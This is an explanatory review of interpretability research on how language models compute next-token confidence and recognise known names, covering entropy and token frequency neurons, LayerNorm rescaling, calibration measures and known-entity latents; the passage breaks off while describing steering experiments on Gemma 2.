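# How language models compute confidence and recognise what they know

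## What does it mean for a model to have internal confidence?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. A chatbot writes an answer by repeatedly picking a fragment, adding it to the text and computing the probabilities again. Such systems are prone to hallucination, meaning fluent text that is false or that nothing available to the model supports. A hallucinated answer usually looks just like a sound one, so researchers have looked inside models for signals that distinguish the two. "Internal confidence" is a loose name for several such quantities, and a finding about one often doesn't apply to another.

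### From a question to a probability

When a model is given the question "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Michael" and "Jordan" are separate tokens, each with its own position. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table it learned in training. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, that vector is a list of 768 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, so the vector after layer ten is the vector after layer nine plus layer ten's output. This running sum, which begins with the starting vector, is called the residual stream.

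In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted, transformed mixture of their vectors to the residual stream at the given position. Heads can't use later positions, so in "Michael Jordan" only the vector at "Jordan" can combine both names. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number, its activation, from the incoming vector, then adds its own output vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream.

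After the final layer, LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size. The unembedding matrix turns the result into logits, one raw score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose only three tokens compete, with logits of 5 for "basketball", 3 for "baseball" and 2 for "golf". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If all three logits are halved, the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The ranking stays the same, but the output is less certain. Its entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.76 to 1.31 bits. A component that shrinks all the logits together can therefore make a model's output less certain without changing its answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language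 Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes final-layer neurons, called entropy neurons, that do this through LayerNorm.

### How a fact reaches the answer

That doesn't explain where "basketball" comes from. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) recall facts. Both models are small and old by today's standards. They used about 1,200 queries per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those that the model completed correctly.

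The process starts at the last token of the name, the only position in the name that can draw on all of it. The early MLP layers add associations with the subject to the vector at that position. Geva and colleagues identified these associations by passing the vector through the unembedding, as if it came from the final layer, and listing the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana in GPT-J, the list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the early MLP outputs at that position in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

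Meanwhile, the rest of the sentence, which specifies what kind of fact is needed, feeds into the final position. Attention heads in the upper layers then move the matching attribute from the name to that position. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. In 68% of the GPT-2 queries, the top token of at least one attention update was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31% for MLP updates. Before a head brought the answer to the top, it ranked on average only about 1,000th among the tokens readable at the name, so the heads do more than copy. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar circuit in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

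*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that several kinds of attention head add separately to the answer for prompts of the form "plays the sport of". Subject heads attend to the name and extract its attributes, sometimes irrelevant ones. Relation heads attend to the words about sport and do not favour the right attribute for the person. Mixed heads do both. The logit of "basketball" is therefore a sum of partial contributions, some of which would presumably be there even for an athlete who never existed. This means a model can give a sport a fairly high probability without having retrieved a fact about the person.

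### Four things that share the name

The 84% on "basketball" is a next-token probability, or token confidence. When an answer has several tokens, researchers have to combine their probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low just because they are long. Token confidence applies to a particular wording, so a model that divides its probability between "basketball" and "He played basketball" looks unsure even though both answers state the same fact.

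Confidence can also mean an internal state that predicts correctness. This state is a pattern in the residual stream that tends to differ between questions the model will get right and questions it will get wrong. The pattern may be present before the answer begins, and it need not show in the output.

Whether a model answers or declines is behaviour, which developers shape directly. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google included examples that encourage refusals when it trained the chat version of Gemma 2. A company could presumably make a model decline more often without changing which facts it can recall.

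The last kind of confidence is verbal confidence, the score a model states, such as "90% sure" or a rating on a scale. The model generates this score token by token, like any other text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) presents evidence that the score reflects more than the token probability of the answer.

A model's decision to abstain can carry some information about correctness that its reported confidence does not. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model was shown its own answer and either committed it to a fictitious user or abstained. Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model from Google, rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark. It answered fewer than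 half of them correctly, as did the other three models. Yet in every pairing of model and benchmark, including Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, the model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Inside Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the vectors just after the answer already encoded the later decision to commit or abstain, along a direction roughly at right angles to the one that tracked correctness.

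### Grading a confidence signal

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence (often ten bins of equal width), finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right, and gives ten more at 50% and gets five right, the gaps are 0.30 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15.

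AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Assigning confidences at random would give 0.5 on average.

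A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, which means its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC can also change in real models while ECE stays almost the same. Kim and Kang took fixed answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets and measured the token probability of the same answers in different contexts. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, but average ECE hardly changed (0.309 and 0.308) because scores that were mostly too low had become too high.

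The stated scores in that study had an AUROC of 0.702, so they looked better than token confidence in one context and worse in the other. Kumaran read token confidence at the moment of answering, where it should do well, and it outperformed ratings on a ten-label scale, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 across models and benchmarks against 0.53 to 0.65 for the ratings. A claim that token probabilities are more or less trustworthy than stated scores therefore means little unless it specifies where the probability was read. In four models tested in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence and token confidence each helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the other.

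### What the tools can prove

Anyone can collect a model's token probabilities and stated scores, at least if the model is open. Examining its internal states requires special tools, which differ in what they can establish.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. If a probe trained on some questions separates right answers from wrong ones on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness, but later layers may not use it. For example, when a question asks for Michael Jordan's birthplace, a probe on the activations at "Jordan" might recover his sport, even though the sport plays no part in the answer.

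Sparse autoencoders rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, without the researcher picking a property in advance. Their training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many directions at once. Each direction is called a latent, or feature, and has an activation strength on every token. Researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text on which it activates. Ferrando and colleagues used this method to find known-entity latents, which activate mostly on names that the model can recall facts about. They also found a latent in Gemma 2B IT, an earlier chat model, that activates on phrases about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Its activation just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The latent is therefore an internal state that predicts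 correctness, but the AUROC alone, like a probe result, shows only that the information is present.

To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see how the model's behaviour changes. Steering does this by adding a chosen direction to the model's internal vector. Ferrando and colleagues used steering vectors about twice as long as the residual stream they were added to, which is unusual in normal operation, and repeated the test with ten random latents to check whether any vector of that size would have the same effect. Ablation removes a component, by setting its output to zero or fixing it at its average, to test what depends on it. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, say from a prompt about a real singer into one about an invented singer, and measures how much of the first run's answer this restores.

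Evidence from interventions is also limited. Steering can show that a direction is able to change a model's behaviour, but not that it ordinarily does so. Ablating the direction tests this more directly. Blocking a connection at one layer may have little effect if the information already crossed at an earlier layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

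Researchers also disagree about which units to change. Much of the field moved from individual neurons to learned features because a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, but recent work supports using neurons again. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are predictable and easy to describe. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases.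 In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Model size complicates the choice between neurons and latents as units of analysis. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models in a family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 to about 286,000 in the largest. Research on confidence uses both units, since entropy neurons are neurons and the detectors for familiar names are latents. The measured effects of steering or ablating a unit hold whichever kind of unit proves better, though the unit's label might turn out to be wrong.

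### Confidence from the answer, or about it

Psychologists who study human decisions also distinguish between first-order and second-order confidence. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) sets out this distinction mathematically. First-order confidence comes from the same internal signal that produced the answer. Second-order confidence comes from evaluating that answer using a related but distinct signal, much as one person might judge another's performance.

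Someone judging whether a pattern is moving left or right will say "right" if the signal favours "right". First-order confidence in that choice can never fall below 50%, because a signal that favoured "left" would have produced the other answer. A purely first-order system can therefore be unsure, but it cannot conclude that it has just made a mistake, which people often do.

The softmax probability of a model's own answer is first-order in this sense. The 50% floor disappears when there are thousands of tokens to choose from, but if the model always outputs its most probable token, the distribution that selected the token still cannot rank another one above it. To later judge another answer better, the model needs some other source. That source could be a separate evaluation, but it could also be new evidence that arrives after the choice, which can push confidence below one half in Fleming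 and Daw's models. Tests for self-monitoring in language models therefore have to show more than that a model sometimes reverses itself.

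## How do single neurons change how certain the next word looks?

Researchers have analysed how models compute the probability of the next token more fully than they have any other kind of confidence. Much of this work concerns a handful of neurons in the last layer. These neurons hardly affect which token is most probable, but they change how much more probable it is than the others.

### Long output vectors with no visible effect

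Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, found the first of these neurons by accident. They were building a tool that draws the flow of information through GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer version of the 2019 model, when they noticed neurons that seemed to be active on every input. In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons ranked among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had unusually long output vectors. When Katz and Belinkov passed the vectors through the unembedding, the resulting distributions were flatter than usual, although a long vector would be expected to raise some tokens' scores a lot and lower others a lot. They guessed that the neurons add something like a constant bias to the residual stream, but did not intervene on them to check.

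Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found the same sort of neuron by looking at large weights. GPT-2's training penalises large weights (weight decay), so a neuron should keep a long output vector only if the vector reduces prediction errors enough to outweigh the penalty. Most of the neurons with the longest vectors fired mainly at the very start of a text. One exception was neuron 945 in the last layer of one GPT-2 Medium model, which had the 15th largest weights in the network but the most even effect on the logits of any neuron.

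Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a neuron that adds 3 to every logit changes no probabilities. The usual measure of a neuron's direct influence is therefore the variance, across the vocabulary, of the cosine similarity between the neuron's output vector and each token's row of the unembedding matrix. For neuron 945 this variance was tiny. The neuron is in the last layer, so it could not affect the output through later layers either, and it was unclear why training had produced it.

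Gurnee and colleagues suspected that LayerNorm was involved. They forced the neuron's activation to a series of higher values and did the same to 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. Raising neuron 945 made LayerNorm divide by a much larger number and increased the entropy of the output, while the rank of the correct next token mostly didn't change. The effect resembles that of temperature, a number that software can divide all the logits by before picking a token, to make the output more or less varied. They called neuron 945 an entropy neuron. In the layer before, they found a neuron whose output vector points in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.89), and raising it made the output more certain. But they cautioned that forcing a neuron's activation doesn't show how the model ordinarily uses it, and in some cases raising the entropy neuron lowered the entropy.

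### How a longer vector makes the output less certain

Stolfo and colleagues worked out the mechanism. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and then divides by their standard deviation, which is the same as dividing by the vector's length and multiplying by a constant. The unembedding matrix, U, turns the result into logits. If x is the residual stream with its average removed, |x| is its length and c is the constant, then

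logits = c · Ux / |x|

Suppose that x has two parts at right angles to each other, x = s + n, where s lies in directions that affect the logits and n lies in directions that U almost ignores, so that Un is close to zero. Then

logits ≈ c · Us / √(|s|² + |n|²)

The ignored part, n, no longer appears in the numerator but still adds to the denominator. If a neuron makes n longer, every logit shrinks by the same factor, so the gaps between them narrow.

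Take the logits of 5, 3 and 2 for "basketball", "baseball" and "golf" again, and suppose that n is zero. An entropy neuron now adds a vector at right angles to s and √3 (about 1.73) times as long. By Pythagoras's theorem, this makes the residual stream √(1 + 3) = 2 times as long. LayerNorm then divides by twice as much, which halves the logits. The probability of "basketball" falls from 84% to 63%, the ranking stays the same, and the entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.91 nats (a nat, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). A temperature of 2 would give the same result.

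The geometry also suggests why these neurons tend to have such long vectors. A push at right angles to the stream shrinks the logits by only 0.5% if it is a tenth as long as the stream, but by about 11% if it is half as long. If the stream already has a component in the ignored directions, a neuron can also push against that component, which shortens the stream and sharpens the output. This is consistent with the behaviour of the opposite-pointing neuron, and it might explain the odd cases where raising the entropy neuron's activation reduced entropy.

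This mechanism requires directions that have almost no effect on the logits. There is no obvious reason for U to have any, since in GPT-2 Small it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 and could let every direction affect the logits. Stolfo and colleagues looked for them with a singular value decomposition, which splits the action of a matrix into perpendicular input directions and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches vectors in that direction. Sorted from largest to smallest, the 768 singular values drop sharply to nearly zero at around number 755. Stolfo and colleagues call the remaining dozen or so directions an effective null space. (The matrix would send vectors in a true null space to exactly zero, but vectors in this one can still shift the ranking of next words a little.) The output vectors of the six entropy neurons they selected lie almost entirely in this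 space, whereas a random vector would have only about an eighth of its length there.

Training has thus left part of the residual stream almost useless for choosing tokens. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, which randomly sets entries of a vector to zero during training and so encourages the model to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small open research model, that were identical except that one was trained with dropout on the residual stream. That version had smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so. The comparison covers only one pair of very small models, and it is evidence about the null space more than about the neurons that use it.

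### Testing the route through LayerNorm

Gurnee and colleagues had forced a neuron to unusual values. Stolfo and colleagues instead fixed each neuron at its average activation over 25,600 tokens of web text, an ablation that removes its ordinary variation. They then measured the size of the change in the model's loss on each token, whether up or down. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is very high when the model is confident and wrong. The average size of the change is the neuron's total effect. They repeated the ablation with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value to measure the direct effect, which is the part that doesn't depend on rescaling.

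For 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects were about equal. For the six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, which for some of them was only a small fraction of the total. Most analyses of how a component affects the logits treat LayerNorm's divisor as fixed, so they would have missed these neurons.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Microsoft's Phi-2, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA2 7B, the largest model in the study. LLaMA2 uses a variant of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the average, but this doesn't affect the argument. Ablating LLaMA2's entropy neurons changed the entropy of the output but seldom changed the top token. Rescaling accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and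 colleagues could only suggest that differences in architecture and training explain this gap.

Long output vectors first drew attention to entropy neurons, but they don't work as a definition because not all entropy neurons have them. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, searched five models for last-layer neurons that point into the null space and affect the logits evenly. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that met both conditions had shorter output vectors than the rest.

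A more drastic test is to remove the step on which the mechanism depends, LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced it with division by a fixed number, the average standard deviation, in all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model, so they converted one LayerNorm block at a time and retrained briefly after each change. On a filtered test set, the finished models had a loss only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model of the same size.

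With a fixed divisor, n drops out of the formula, so entropy neurons should stop working, and they did. When Baroni and colleagues held the three strongest ones in GPT-2 Medium at their average values, the loss rose in the original model but did not change in the model without LayerNorm. The effect was also much weaker in a control model that was retrained in the same way but kept LayerNorm. Retraining therefore caused some of the decline, but only removing LayerNorm eliminated the effect.

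The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and expected calibration error rose to 0.034. The largest model's average loss on The Pile, a large public text collection, was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the median losses were nearly the same (1.09 and 1.01). A very small number of texts raised the average, apparently because the model made extremely confident errors on them.

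Baroni and colleagues think the rise in overconfidence is too large to be explained by the loss of the entropy neurons alone. They suggest that attention heads and MLPs also work less well on inputs whose size is no longer standardised. One way to estimate the entropy neurons' share would be to ablate all of them in the original model and see how much of the drop in entropy this reproduces.

### Neurons that track how common a word is

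When all the logits shrink towards zero, the output moves towards a uniform distribution, in which "the" is no more likely than a rare fragment of a chemical name. Even with no information about what comes next, a model would predict better by falling back on how often each token occurs in general. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M does roughly this. The less certain its output was, the closer it tended to be to the overall token frequencies, which they could count because the model's training text is public.

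They then looked for neurons that move the output along this direction, which gives each token's logit a value of log p minus the average of log p over the vocabulary, where p is the token's frequency. Adding a times this direction to the logits multiplies each token's probability by p raised to the power a, before the probabilities are normalised to sum to 1. If one token is 100 times as common as another, adding half of the direction multiplies the odds in favour of the common token by 10. A rare token that was five times as likely as the common one becomes half as likely. Moving along this direction can therefore change the model's answer, which a pure rescaling of the logits cannot do.

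The test followed the same plan as the one for entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues held a neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in loss. They then restored the logits' original position along the frequency direction and measured again. For a few neurons in the last layer, this removed much of the effect, and they named these token frequency neurons. They found such neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small as well. In GPT-2 Small, however, the entropy neurons changed the output's distance from the token frequencies much more than the token frequency neurons did.

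When one of these neurons, number 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, is more active, the output moves closer to the token frequencies and becomes less certain. Surprisingly, its output vector pushes common tokens down and rare ones up. Stolfo and colleagues take this to mean that the model would otherwise predict common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings the output closer to the frequencies.

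Other work suggests that models store this fallback in a few entries of the residual stream. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied last-layer entries that take extreme values on most inputs in many recent models. They traced these outliers to a simple heuristic of always predicting frequent words, which the rest of the vector can outweigh when the context calls for a different word. The always-active neurons in *VISIT* may be part of the same mechanism. Katz and Belinkov noted that those neurons have a few very large weights that help to create outlier entries, and that at least one such neuron in each late layer favours function words, such as "the", when read through the unembedding.

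An exploratory forum post, *finding the uncertainty vector in gpt2 scale transformers*, tracks how such an entry forms in a small GPT-2-style model. After 600 training steps, a residual stream made up only of entry 275 (out of 768) would produce roughly the general token frequencies. Neurons in the MLPs can push the stream further along this entry when the context is ambiguous and back when the context settles the next token. The entry seems to have gained this role by chance, because the word "the" happened to start training with an unusually large negative value there and training amplified the difference. Two other entries have a similar role, one for the start of a document and one for the middle of a word. Models with a bias term in their unembedding may not develop the same structure, because they can store the token frequencies in that term, which this model lacks.

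### Hedging when text repeats

A neuron that makes a model less certain raises its loss whenever the top token is right. In the worked example, halving the logits raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.46 nats if "basketball" comes next, but lowers it from 3.17 to 1.96 if "golf" does. A small increase in loss on each correct prediction can be worthwhile if it reduces the large loss from a confident error.

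Stolfo and colleagues tested neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small by capping its activation at its average and comparing the loss on each token with and without the cap. Without the cap, the model's loss was slightly higher on tokens it predicted correctly and much lower on tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one passage of web text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting spike in loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern.

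Repeated text makes models very certain. If a text has already contained "A B" and "A" appears again, induction heads (attention heads that look back to what followed the earlier occurrence) raise the probability of "B". Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token stretches of web text and repeated each one immediately. In the second copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy both fell steeply, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. They then capped each neuron's activation at its average from the first copy. Capping neuron 2378 reduced the entropy in the second copy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain.

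Repeats of whole 100-token passages are unusual. In ordinary web text with repeated strings of six tokens, capping the same neuron reduced entropy by at most 20%. Another entropy neuron, 2870, was active mainly on the first few tokens of a repetition and made the output less certain there. Lower certainty makes sense at that point, because a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may well introduce somebody else.

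To test whether the induction heads activate neuron 2378, Stolfo and colleagues switched them off by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text, which heads often attend to when they are inactive. Switching off one head in layer 5 cut the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4. Switching off two more induction heads brought it close to its level on the first copy. Switching off other heads in the same layers made little difference. The heads that make the model more certain of the repeated token therefore also activate, directly or indirectly, a neuron that limits that certainty.

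Token frequency neurons do not always lower confidence. In Pythia 410M, neuron 417 lowers certainty on ordinary correct predictions but raised it in repeated text, where capping the neuron increased the entropy. In that text, the neuron made good predictions slightly better and bad ones worse, the reverse of neuron 2378 in GPT-2.

### Copying from the context or answering from memory

If entropy neurons restrain certainty while a model is copying, they might also affect whether it copies. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts that contradict what the model learned in training, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can answer "Italy" from the context, "France" from memory, or something else. They fixed the selected entropy neurons at their average values and recorded how often the source of the answer changed. As a control, they repeated this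 with 100 random sets of last-layer neurons, each the same size as the entropy neuron set.

The source changed in 0.1% of prompts in Pythia-1.4B and 1.0% in Phi-1.5, with GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in between. Though small, these rates were higher than the rates for 91% to 99% of the random sets, depending on the model. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context.

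In several models, the neurons restrain copying from the context mainly when the model was going to give an answer that matched neither the context nor its memory. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of such answers switched to the one in the context, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Only 0.5% of the answers from memory switched, which is no more than the 0.9% for random neurons, and in GPT-2 none did. The pattern was reversed in Mistral-7B, where 2.2% of the answers from memory switched, compared with 0.6% for random neurons, and none of the answers that matched neither source did. The evidence that the neurons protect memory against a misleading context is therefore weak.

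We would expect such small effects from the LayerNorm mechanism. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, and a neuron that barely changes the ranking can change that token only when two candidates are nearly tied. Fixing the neurons near the top of their range in Llama-3-8B had a much larger effect, changing the source in 99.5% of prompts, but we can learn little from such extreme values about what the neurons do at ordinary levels.

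### Pushing down the likeliest token

An entropy neuron has the same effect on the distribution whichever token is most likely, but other late components lower the probability of particular tokens. In GPT-2 Medium and in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that raise the probability of a related group of tokens become more common after the middle of the network. At the very end, neurons that lower the probability of a group, such as years, are more common. These suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a year-suppressing neuron fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many imperfect neurons, some raising the probability and some lowering it, combine to give a better-calibrated estimate.

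Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, shows a similar effect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced its computations with a replacement model, which approximates the MLPs using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers "Austin". Several features promote that word, but a late feature that typically fires just before "Austin" strongly lowers the word's logit. A feature for "rabbit", found when Claude completed a rhyming couplet, also lowers the logit of its own word, although it raises those of the fragments "ra" and "bit".

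Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate confidence, based on when the features fire and which token they make less likely. They are unsure what exact role the features play, why they are so common and why they are prominent only in late layers. If the features do regulate confidence, they do it without LayerNorm, and a strong enough effect could make a different token the most likely.

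### What sets the neurons' activation

If these neurons help set a model's certainty, changes to them might explain why chat training often leaves models more overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested for such changes in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each original model and its tuned versions, the researchers took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and kept the ten with the most even effect on the logits. The lists for the original and tuned models largely overlapped, and the neurons they shared had nearly the same measurements. The researchers concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

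The comparison covers only the neurons' output weights. If earlier layers send a neuron a different signal after chat training, it could become more or less active and change the model's certainty, even with the same output vector. The filter for long vectors might also have excluded some entropy neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, since Tighidet and colleagues found some with short output vectors in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Ruling out entropy neurons would require comparing their activations in both versions on the same prompts, and preferably ablating them in both.

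Researchers know much less about what activates these neurons than about their effects. The best-studied input is repetition in GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the output of the most important induction head with its average over many repeated texts, which keeps a general sign that text is repeating but removes information about the particular tokens. The activation of neuron 2378 fell only from about 9 to about 8, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to the fact of repetition. But adding the same average to text without repetition did little, which suggests that the neuron also needs some other signal. The induction heads don't act on it directly. For five of the six entropy neurons, the strongest direct inputs included an attention head in the last layer and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10, which must somehow convert the induction heads' signal. Stolfo and colleagues call this evidence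 preliminary.

Some networks do seem to have a signal elsewhere about whether the model will succeed at a task. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "value neurons" whose activity before the first word of a response helps predict whether the response will be correct. Across four small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and two question sets, these neurons distinguished success from failure better on average than token probability, stated confidence or a linear probe on the full internal vector. If value neurons fed into entropy neurons, the certainty of each token would partly reflect the model's chances of getting the whole answer right, but their ability to predict correctness doesn't show that the two are connected.

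Entropy neurons also respond to uncertainty that doesn't come from missing facts, such as uncertainty about how the fragment "Mes" will continue. The experiments on these neurons don't show whether the name of an athlete the model has never encountered would raise their activation.

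## How does a model register that it knows a name?

The middle layers of Gemma 2 2B contain a signal that separates names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. Ferrando and colleagues found it with sparse autoencoders. By adding parts of the signal, called latents, to the residual stream, they could make the chat version of the model decline a question about a famous player or invent facts about one who doesn't exist. Later studies have reproduced much of this, but suggest that the model normally relies on the individual latents less than the original experiments implied.

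### Sorting names by what the model can recall

The search needed a list of names the model knows and a list of names it doesn't. Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had the base model, the version trained only to predict text, finish sentences about each one, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped names with only one right answer.

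They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and split it into latents with Gemma Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2. They gave each latent a separation score, the share of known names on which it fires minus the share of unknown names. For latents that fire more often on unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. Suppose a latent fires on 10 of 200 known players (5%) and on 70 of 100 unknown players (70%). Its unknown separation score is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. A perfect detector would score 1, and a latent that fires about equally often on both groups would score about 0.

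Ferrando and colleagues ranked latents by their worst score across the four types, because a latent could score high on players by detecting something specific to basketball. If the latent above scored only 0.20 on cities, it would rank below one that scored 0.50 on all four types. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. They used the top-ranked remaining latents as the known-entity latent and the unknown-entity latent.

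In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The most general latents were also in the middle layers. The known-entity latent fires on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", so a small change to a famous name can be enough to change which latent fires. Ferrando and colleagues found the same layer pattern in Gemma 2 9B and, with a different set of autoencoders, in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

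### New songs and predictable names

A model can't have learned facts about songs released after its training data ends, so these songs can be used to test the latents without relying on the labels. Ferrando and colleagues tried 283 such titles. The unknown-entity latent fired on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-entity latent fired on 6%, 22% and 13% respectively. The unknown-entity latent fired more often in all three models, as expected, but it still missed many of the songs. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of them activated neither latent. The known-entity latent should be expected to fire on some new songs, because they often reuse old titles.

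The latents do not appear to simply track how predictable each token is. A latent that did so would look like a detector of known names, because a model can predict the end of "12 Angry Men" from its beginning but cannot do the same for an unfamiliar title. Ferrando and colleagues compared the latents' activations on ordinary web text with the probability that the model had given to each token. The correlations were close to zero in all three models, with the largest at 0.067. The unknown-entity latent tended to fire on tokens that were less predictable than average, but it did not fire on most unpredictable tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, it fired on only about 0.5% of all tokens.

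### Making a model decline or invent

To see whether the latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer questions about unknown names. They asked it 100 such questions and counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of a list of stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. They then steered the model by adding a latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

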